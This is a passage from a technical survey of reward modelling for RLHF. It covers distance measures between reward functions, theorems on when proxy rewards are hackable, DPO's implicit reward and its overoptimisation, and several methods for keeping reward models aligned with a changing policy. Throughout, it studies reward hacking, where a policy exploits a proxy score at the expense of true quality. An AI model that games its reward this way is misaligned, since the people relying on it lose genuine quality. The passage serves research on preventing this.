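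$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where someone has to choose the distributions from which the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ come. For single-turn responses, this amounts to subtracting from each score the average score for the same prompt, plus a constant that the next step ignores. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of steps, and takes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ as the distance. The result is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. Because correlation ignores scale, positive rescaling makes no difference.

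Suppose one reward model scores the wrong name 0, the admission of not knowing 1 and the correct name 2, and a second model scores them 10, 12 and 14. If all three responses have equal weight, the distance between the two models is zero. A third model, with scores of 0, 2 and 1, is at a distance of 0.5 from the first. But if the chosen distribution leaves out the correct name, perhaps because the responses came from a policy that never gives it, the distance between the first and third models falls to zero, even though they disagree about which response is best.

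Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the learned one, the regret from using the policy that is optimal for $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true rewards, and $K$ reflects how well the chosen distribution covers what the optimal policies do. If a policy takes some step $K$ times as often as the distribution includes it, the bound grows by that factor. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions and mostly use uniform ones, which works for small grids. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token responses to a single prompt. If an optimal policy always gives the same one, a uniform distribution makes $K$ about 16 billion, and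 the bound is useless. Drawing responses from a language model would be more sensible, but the distance between two reward models would then depend on which language model was used.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, offer a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping and by changes that leave every action's expected reward the same. Skalse and Abate use the representative with the smallest sum of squares, which for single-turn responses centres each prompt's scores on zero.
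2. Divide each representative by its overall size, unless it is zero everywhere, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the results, for instance as half the square root of the summed squared differences.

The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions order all policies alike. When it isn't zero, it limits the damage. Suppose training on $R_2$ moves a policy from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, and $R_2$ gives $\pi_2$ at least as high a value. Then the loss in true reward satisfies

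$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where the constant $U$ doesn't depend on the reward functions. The bound covers any move that $R_2$ approves, whether or not training reaches an optimum. There is also a matching lower bound, with a smaller constant: some approved move loses at least that much. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the range between the best and worst policies. EPIC lacks this property, because it bounds the loss by the overall size of the rewards, which can be enormous compared with that range.

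The STARC experiments used small artificial environments with 32 states and four actions. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Distances estimated from samples were less accurate. In a simulated task with continuous movements, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, although the true distance was zero. The estimated distance to the function's exact negative was 1.7, so the estimates still ranked the alternatives sensibly. But they are not absolute measures of safety, and the tests used settings very different from language models.

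More basically, both methods need the true reward function to measure how far a reward model is from human values. Experiments with a gold reward have one by construction, but ordinary RLHF does not. The published version of *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests instead measuring the distances among many learned reward models and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at similar results. That would be reasonable if the models' errors were independent. But the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined agreed with one another much better than with the human ranking, so a cluster may form around a shared mistake.

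### When two scores never disagree about an improvement

Perhaps a reward model doesn't need to reproduce the true order exactly. It might leave out some distinctions and still never recommend a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this hope. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

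$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed. A reward function is trivial on the set if it gives all the policies the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent on it if they order the policies identically.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set of policies are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes at least one policy along with every policy that sufficiently small changes to that policy's action probabilities could produce. The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) meets this condition, so if two reward functions never disagree about an improvement within it, they are equivalent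 or at least one of them is trivial.

The reason is that averages are linear, and a single prompt is enough to show it. Subtract the mean from each set of scores, and treat the results as two arrows $r_1$ and $r_2$ with one coordinate per response. If neither is zero and they don't point the same way, change the response probabilities slightly in the direction

$$v=\frac{r_1}{\lVert r_1\rVert}-\frac{r_2}{\lVert r_2\rVert}.$$

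If $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows, then $r_1\cdot v=\lVert r_1\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$ is positive and $r_2\cdot v=-\lVert r_2\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$ is negative, so the average rises under the first score and falls under the second. This happens unless the arrows point the same way, in which case one score is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

Suppose the true scores are again 2 for the correct name, 1 for admitting not knowing and 0 for the wrong name, while a reward model gives 2, 0 and 0. The reward model never ranks a worse response above a better one, and its only error is scoring an admission of not knowing the same as a wrong name. Yet it gives the cautious policy an average of 0 and the guesser 0.8, where the true averages are 1 and 0.8, so training on it would reward guessing.

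If we consider only the three policies that each always give a single response, the conflict disappears. The reward model ties two of them and reverses none, so it is neither equivalent to the true scores nor hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function, every finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently allows a second reward function that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition on the set. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. A set of two policies therefore doesn't qualify, because two non-trivial reward functions either rank the policies the same way, which makes the functions equivalent, or rank them in opposite orders, which makes them hackable.

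Restricting the policies doesn't make every simplification safe. In one example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though that earns fewer points.

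The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. For the same reason, it applies to policies within a given KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response some probability. A KL penalty can limit the loss of true reward during training, but it doesn't remove the disagreements.

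The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversal makes a pair hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to produce it. The definition also counts policies with a low score and high true value, which optimisation would rarely reach. Their conclusion that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is therefore stronger than the theorem supports, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions from it. STARC's bound is more useful here because it allows for reversals and limits the loss they can cause.

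An actual training run passes through a finite number of policies, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reward model that matches human values on every improvement along the way. The same reward model could fail in a run that starts from a different reference policy and passes through different policies, even though it gives each response the same score in both runs.

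## Scores that have a policy built into their definition

Some methods define the score relative to a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) computes the score from the policy being trained. POLAR compares each response with one that represents a target policy, and R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal activity as input.

### The reward implied by a trained policy

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

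$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Developers normally have a reward and look for the policy that is optimal for it. This equation runs the other way: given an optimal policy, it recovers the reward from how much more or less probable each response has become. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in same-prompt comparisons and nobody has to compute $Z(x)$. Putting the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

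$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Developers minimise this loss by adjusting the policy itself. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward. Each training step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one and gives most weight to the pairs the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly.

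In the earlier two-answer example, training at $\beta=1$ raised the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 10 to 45 per cent. The implicit reward of that answer is $\log(0.45/0.10)$, or about 1.51, and that of the Zuma answer is $\log(0.55/0.90)$, or about −0.49. The gap is 2, the same as between the original scores of 2 and 0. The table shows the results for a reference policy that gives each answer half the time.

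| Reference policy (Ramaphosa / Zuma) | Trained policy | Score of Ramaphosa | Score of Zuma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 45% / 55% | 1.51 | −0.49 | 2 |
| 50% / 50%, policy retrained | 88% / 12% | 0.57 | −1.43 | 2 |
| 50% / 50%, policy not retrained | 45% / 55% | −0.10 | 0.09 | about −0.2 |

The same text has a different score in every row. Retraining on the same preferences restores the gap between the two scores, but both are lower than before. Changing only the reference policy reverses their order. A policy therefore has an implicit reward only relative to a stated reference. Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, this score has a natural zero, which a response receives if training left its probability unchanged. But that zero comes from the reference policy, not from anything people chose.

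### Is the relative form only a parameterisation?

People who regard the score as an estimate of human preference can reply that DPO just writes an ordinary reward in another form. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function consistent with Bradley–Terry has an equivalent of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from every score gives this equivalent and keeps the score differences between responses to the same prompt unchanged. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) takes this view when it describes the DPO policy as a by-product of training a reward model from a restricted class.

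The reply is right about what human comparisons determine, since the first two rows of the table have the same gap and differ only in level. But the proof concerns which rewards the formula can represent. Training has to find one of them from a limited set of labels, so the form of the score can affect how it extends to responses that nobody labelled.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source, with the explicit model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90 per cent of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst.

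The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward model to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. After the first round of ordinary DPO, the policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1 per cent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The further rounds raised this to 13.9 per cent with the explicit model's labels and 11.1 per cent with the implicit model's.

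Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one tends to raise the others. An implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of particular tokens, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, it may make "Certainly" less likely, even though the two mean the same here.

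To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer a few stock phrases of agreement to a few of disagreement. Both ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

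The results were less extreme with ordinary chat data. After training on the UltraFeedback dataset, explicit models averaged 75 per cent accuracy on its test set and implicit rewards 65 per cent. On paraphrased or translated versions of the test responses, the figures were 67 and 60 per cent. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit rewards did better, by 72 per cent to 62. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward did not explain the gap. The weakness seems to come more from computing a score out of token probabilities than from measuring it against another policy.

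An implicit reward can also identify correct answers accurately when its policy fails to produce them. Razin and colleagues trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It picked the correct route in 99 per cent of new comparisons, but the same language model produced no correct routes. This is possible because the score measures the relative change in an answer's probability. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to seven in a billion, its implicit reward is about 2 at $\beta=1$, but the policy will still almost never give that answer.

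### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight decline in its dialogue results late in training was overoptimisation. Its summarisation results in the original experiments were better than those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO.

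A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it happens readily. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ so that each policy had a different KL budget, a limit on how far it could move from the reference. Since there was no gold reward model, they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

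With all three methods, the win rate rose as the KL budget grew and then fell. Policies with large budgets often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated less and showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Penalising length changed the pattern but did not remove the decline, so the policies were not just exploiting a preference for long summaries.

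The implicit reward also gave little warning that the win rate would fall. Among models of the same size, its accuracy at picking the preferred response had no discernible relationship with the win rate. Its level is misleading too, because the preferred responses usually score lower as training goes on. Developers generally fine-tune the reference policy on those responses first, so the responses resemble its own output. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference policy's own responses is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever the policies differ. The win rate rose and then fell while this average kept falling. The average score of the preferred responses mostly reflected how far the policy had moved from the reference policy.

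Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to how little the labels constrain the policy. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability has the lowest possible DPO loss. It could give A and B 50 per cent each, or give them 1 per cent each and C the remaining 98. These labels wouldn't determine C's score in an explicit reward model either, but reinforcement learning would at least penalise the policy for moving towards C. The DPO loss includes only labelled responses, so the shift to C does not increase the loss. In a small artificial task with a single labelled comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

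Later researchers have tried to correct this. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the loss by a ratio that accounts for the reference policy's distribution. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO can still produce long, repetitive answers to simple questions, and proposes limiting how much training changes the network's weights as well as its outputs. According to *Suan* (2026), most direct alignment methods share one general objective. The 2024 results may therefore apply well beyond the three methods tested, although the largest model in that study was small by current standards.

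### POLAR: scoring against a target policy

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use the same formula as DPO to make a different point. If a reward is the log-ratio between an optimal policy and the initial one, then a reward model in effect measures a difference between policies. Their method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), therefore trains a model to recognise such differences before showing it any human preferences.

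For each prompt, they take two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one language model and a third, $b$, from another. The reward model reads the prompt and two responses together and returns one number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss to make the score for the matching pair higher:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

Each response is labelled with the model that wrote it, so the data need no annotators. In a shorter second stage, people rank three responses from a single policy. The reward model compares each of the other two with the best and learns to score the second-best higher than the worst.

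In reinforcement learning, every prompt comes with a reference response, written by a person or a strong language model, that represents the target policy. The reward model scores the policy's response by comparing it with this reference, so the score depends on both texts. For example, the short answer "Jacob Zuma" should score higher when the reference is another terse, wrong answer than when it is GPT-4's careful one.

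Dou and colleagues report that, given the top-ranked response as a reference, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model chose the second-ranked response over the third-ranked one 81 per cent of the time on science and technology questions, against 54.8 per cent for the best competing reward model. When they used the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model to train Llama 3.1 8B, Llama's average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3. A competing reward model ten times larger raised it only to 49.6. The smaller POLAR model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted preferences about as well as the larger one but raised the average only to 52.7.

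The competing reward models were not given the references during reinforcement learning, so that comparison is uneven. A test on another policy, InternLM3 8B, separates the effect of the references from that of the first training stage, in which the reward model learns to tell policies apart. The policy's average started at 56.4, and training it to imitate the references did not change that. A conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings raised the average to 59.7. Adding references raised it to 60.8, and adding the first training stage as well raised it to 63.2. The first stage therefore added 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 from the references.

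POLAR's score is relative to the target policy, not to the policy in training. The reward model stays frozen while the policy in training changes, so that policy can move towards text that the model scores inaccurately. In the human rankings that POLAR learns from, the reference is always the best of the three ranked responses, so the rankings contain no example of a response that beats its reference. POLAR might therefore penalise a policy for improving on the target.

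### R2M: a score that changes with the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) make the score depend on the policy as it trains. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states $h$ as well as the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, so the score becomes $r(x,y,h)$. The hidden states are the numbers that the policy's last layer computes as it processes the text. When the policy changes, $h$ changes, so the same response to the same prompt can receive a different score.

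A small added module extracts information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own summary of the text. The hidden states get little weight at first and more as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats the higher as preferred, and trains the reward model on that pair. An extra loss term penalizes the reward model for giving all the responses nearly equal scores. The method needs no new human labels, and it takes little compute because only the added module and the final scoring layer change.

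With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4 per cent under ordinary reinforcement learning to 34.5 per cent. With the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, the rate rose from 21.9 to 24.8, and on Reddit summaries a different policy went from 75.3 to 81.6. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, brought Llama to 31.0, so both the updates and the hidden states seem to help. The updates are essential, because when Huang and colleagues supplied hidden states but left the reward model untrained, the result was 24.4, worse than ordinary training and about as bad as supplying random noise.

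They also found that policies trained with R2M moved further from the reference and earned higher scores, which they interpret as resistance to overoptimisation. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, because the reward model was changing too. Training it on pairs ordered by its own scores tends to widen the gaps between those scores, which has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. The win rates are better evidence, since they come from an outside judge. But if a bad response gets the top score in its group, R2M trains the reward model to prefer it more strongly, and no human label corrects the mistake.

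R2M's scores can change during training even if people's preferences don't depend on the policy. If R2M scores the same two responses 1 point apart early in training and 3 points apart later, it has made conflicting predictions about the same judges, and at most one can be right. On UltraFeedback's test comparisons, the later scores were more accurate. The original reward model's accuracy was 72.3 per cent. Accuracy fell to about 69 per cent when Huang and colleagues first added the hidden states, then rose to between 77 and 79 per cent after training.

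## The score as an estimate tied to the responses that were labelled

Even a frozen reward model that takes only the prompt and the response as input can depend on a policy, because some policy wrote the responses that people compared to produce its training data. On this view, the score is a fitted estimate that is most reliable for responses like those the annotators saw. If no set of scores can reproduce all their choices, even which of two responses scores higher can depend on what else the policy wrote.

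### When annotators disagree

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If developers collect comparisons only between A and B, A wins 60 per cent of them and scores about 0.41 points higher than B.

Now suppose they collect equally many comparisons of all three pairs. A wins 60 per cent of the time against each of B and C, a total of 1.2. B wins only 40 per cent of the time against A but always beats C, a total of 1.4. As in Xing's example, the fit orders responses by their total wins, so B now scores about 0.31 points higher than A. Even with unlimited labels, the fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose B over A, although only 40 per cent do.

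In practice a policy often determines which pairs people compare, since developers sample both responses from it. Write $\pi(k)$ for the probability that the policy writes response $k$, $P(y\succ k)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $k$ (one half when the two are identical), and $s$ for the fitted scores. If the scores can take any values, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_k \pi(k)\,\sigma\big(s(y)-s(k)\big)=\sum_k \pi(k)\,P(y\succ k)$$

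for every response $y$ that the policy can write. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) uses this condition to argue that scores which cannot match the true preferences must depend on the policy that supplied the responses. The fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy's own output, but it can be wrong about particular pairs. Because the left side rises with $s(y)$, the scores rank responses by that average win rate.

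In the example, A's average win rate exceeds B's by $0.1-0.5c$, where $c$ is the share of the policy's responses that are C. A therefore scores higher than B if C makes up less than a fifth of the responses, and lower if it makes up more. The following table shows the fit when the policy produces A and B equally often.

| Share of responses that are C | A's score minus B's | Predicted share choosing A over B | Actual share |
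|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 33% | −0.31 | 42% | 60% |
| 50% | −0.76 | 32% | 60% |

The score also depends on the labelling format. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers often ask for a ranking of several responses and convert it into pairs. If annotators ranked A, B and C together, every pair would appear equally often, which would favour B even if the policy seldom writes C.

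### Borda count and hidden context

B's total of 1.4 is also its result under the Borda count voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, so A averages 1.2 points per voter and B averages 1.4. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry scores put responses in the same order as Borda count whenever hidden context affects the choices. Hidden context is anything that influences a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. The proof assumes that developers draw pairs uniformly from all the alternatives and that the scores can take any values. When a policy supplies the pairs, its probabilities replace the equal weights, as in the table.

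Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count in effect averages the percentiles at which annotators would place a response among the alternatives. How strongly an annotator feels about a response matters only to the extent that it changes where they rank it. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give that information a low score, even though the minority who need the grant lose far more than the majority gain.

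The scores order responses by their average value to people if people's departures from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, and a mild technical condition also holds. The requirement of a shared distribution fails in the Pell Grant case, where opinions about one kind of response vary much more than opinions about the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

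Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the 60 per cent who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's total falls to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins with 1.2. Annotators who understand this could influence the reward model by lying about responses they don't care about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in HH-RLHF, a real dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52 per cent of pairs, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for one trained on both. They also trained models that predict a range of possible values for each response.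 Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced the rate to 13 per cent, but accuracy on helpfulness was about two percentage points lower than with the ordinary combined model.

An average win rate is a good thing to measure, so one could still regard the score as a measurement. But the average is taken over the responses a particular policy writes, so that policy is part of the definition of what is measured.

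### When the network cannot represent the true reward

The Bradley–Terry formula can fail when annotators disagree, however flexible the network is. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a different failure, in which people choose according to some true Bradley–Terry reward but the reward model's network cannot represent it exactly.

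For example, suppose the quality of an answer rises with its length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line relating score to length. If a policy mostly writes answers of 100 to 200 words, the best line slopes upwards, and training on it pushes the policy towards longer answers. Once the policy mostly writes 400 to 500 words, the best line for its answers slopes downwards, but the old reward model still gives longer answers higher scores. The original policy may have occasionally written a 450-word answer, and unlimited data would include many of them. A reward model that could fit a curve would learn from those answers that quality eventually falls. A straight line fitted to the same data would still slope upwards, because the short answers outweigh the long ones.

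In general, let $\mathcal{L}_i(r)$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss of reward function $r$ on pairs written by policy $\pi_i$, and let $r_i$ be the function with the lowest such loss among those the network can represent. Developers normally fit the reward model to responses from the first policy, $\pi_1$, so with unlimited data they get $r_1$. By the definition of $r_i$,

$$\mathcal{L}_i(r_1)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_i(r_i).$$

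If the network can represent the true reward and each policy gives every response nonzero probability, $r_1$ and $r_i$ both equal the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. The two sides are then equal, and it doesn't matter which policy supplied the data. Otherwise the left side is generally larger. When it is, no number of labels from the first policy will give the best fit for later policies, and the updates computed from the scores generally point in the wrong direction.

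It is hard to say how often this happens with real reward models. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold reward model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that no finite network could capture. This builds misspecification into the experiments, so they can't show how severe it is in practice. Sun and colleagues' convergence proof suggests that misspecification is less of a concern, at least for large networks and smoothly varying rewards. A flexible network trained on only a handful of 450-word answers may also misjudge them. Its errors would look the same as those from misspecification, but more labels from the first policy would eventually fix only the errors caused by too little data.

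### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model for the current policy without collecting new responses or labels. They multiply each old comparison's loss by an importance weight, which measures how much more likely the current policy is to write that pair of responses than the first policy was:

$$\mathcal{L}_i(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\!\left[\,w\,\ell(r)\right],\qquad w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

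Here $\ell(r)$ is the ordinary loss on one comparison. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each of the two responses as the policy that generated them, their comparison counts four times as much. The annotators' choice probabilities cancel from the numerator and denominator of $w$ because people are assumed to judge a pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. So preferences don't depend on the policy, as in the measurement view, but the best estimate of them does.

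The weights can change the order of the three responses' scores. If the old comparisons cover all three pairs equally and the current policy no longer produces C, every comparison that includes C gets zero weight. Only comparisons of A with B remain, and A's score rises above B's even though no new comparisons were collected.

Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error from having only $N$ comparisons. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward function that minimises the weighted loss on those comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

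$$\mathcal{L}_i(\tilde r)-\mathcal{L}_i(r_i)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the network's score gaps could fit random labels on $N$ comparisons. For networks of bounded size, both terms on the right shrink to zero as $N$ grows. The bound concerns the distance from the best function the network can represent, so it offers no guarantee about the remaining distance between that function and human preferences.

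Its weakness is that the weight $W$ can become very large. Suppose the current policy is 1.2 times as likely as the first policy to write each token of two 50-token responses. The weight for the pair is then $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million. A few such pairs would dominate the fit, so the reward model would depend heavily on chance. Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights only in a two-dimensional toy problem. There, refitting a tiny reward model twice led to a nearly optimal policy, while ordinary training stalled. For language models, they reduced the variance by raising each weight to the power 0.001. This turns 83 million into about 1.02, so the refitted model learned from nearly the same mixture of data as before.

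In their language model experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and judged the results. They alternated between refitting the reward model and training the policy, usually for two or three stages. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the dataset's own summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary PPO training and 73.6 per cent after three corrected stages. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figure rose from 80.5 to 89.6 per cent. The gains were smaller on short chatbot questions, where the same two models went from 21.3 to 24.5 per cent and from 66.1 to 69.5 per cent. Summarisation also improved when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, rising from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

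These improvements are substantial, but the updated reward model may not be responsible for most of them. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues also reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In one summarisation run, resetting the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent. The full method reached 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 per cent with three, so resetting the penalty accounted for about two thirds of the three-stage gain.

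The strength of the weights had no clear effect either. With two stages, raising the weights to the power 0.001 gave a win rate of 74.3 per cent, 0.003 gave 70.0, 0.01 gave 74.3 and 0.03 gave 72.2, against 64.4 for ordinary PPO. If the gain came mainly from matching the reward model to the current policy, stronger weights should help until the variance became a problem. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the whole procedure works than of why it works, and each of these comparisons used only one run per setting.

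The method also requires the probability that the first policy would write each labelled response. Datasets such as PRISM, which mix responses from many language models, usually don't record these probabilities.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

The more direct remedy is to have people label the current policy's responses. In iterated RLHF, developers sample pairs of responses from the latest policy, collect labels, train a new reward model and train the policy again. They can also use the new labels to audit the old reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers, and each round added labels for 1,000 instructions.

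Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance, provided the policy restarted from the reference each time. The improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design tested.

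Wolf and colleagues also measured the difference between the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. Within each round, the difference began to rise again once the policy had moved past the kind of responses labelled in that round. It rose fastest in the first round. One would expect this if new labels make the score reliable near the policy whose responses were labelled, and further training then moves the policy away.

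Wolf and colleagues got higher gold scores when they trained the reward model on labels pooled from every round than when they used only the latest labels, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. If a reward model only had to be accurate for the latest policy, labels from that policy alone should be the best training data. Part of the improvement came from having more labels, since the pooled data contained four times as many by the fourth round. When they kept the number of labels constant by sampling from all the rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest labels alone.

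A policy may not recover even when the reward model's accuracy is restored. When each round continued from the last trained policy instead of the reference, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward models were trained with newer labels. Wolf and colleagues think the policy was by then producing too narrow a range of responses for further training to improve it. Starting each round from a mixture of earlier policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover.

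### How much an error can grow

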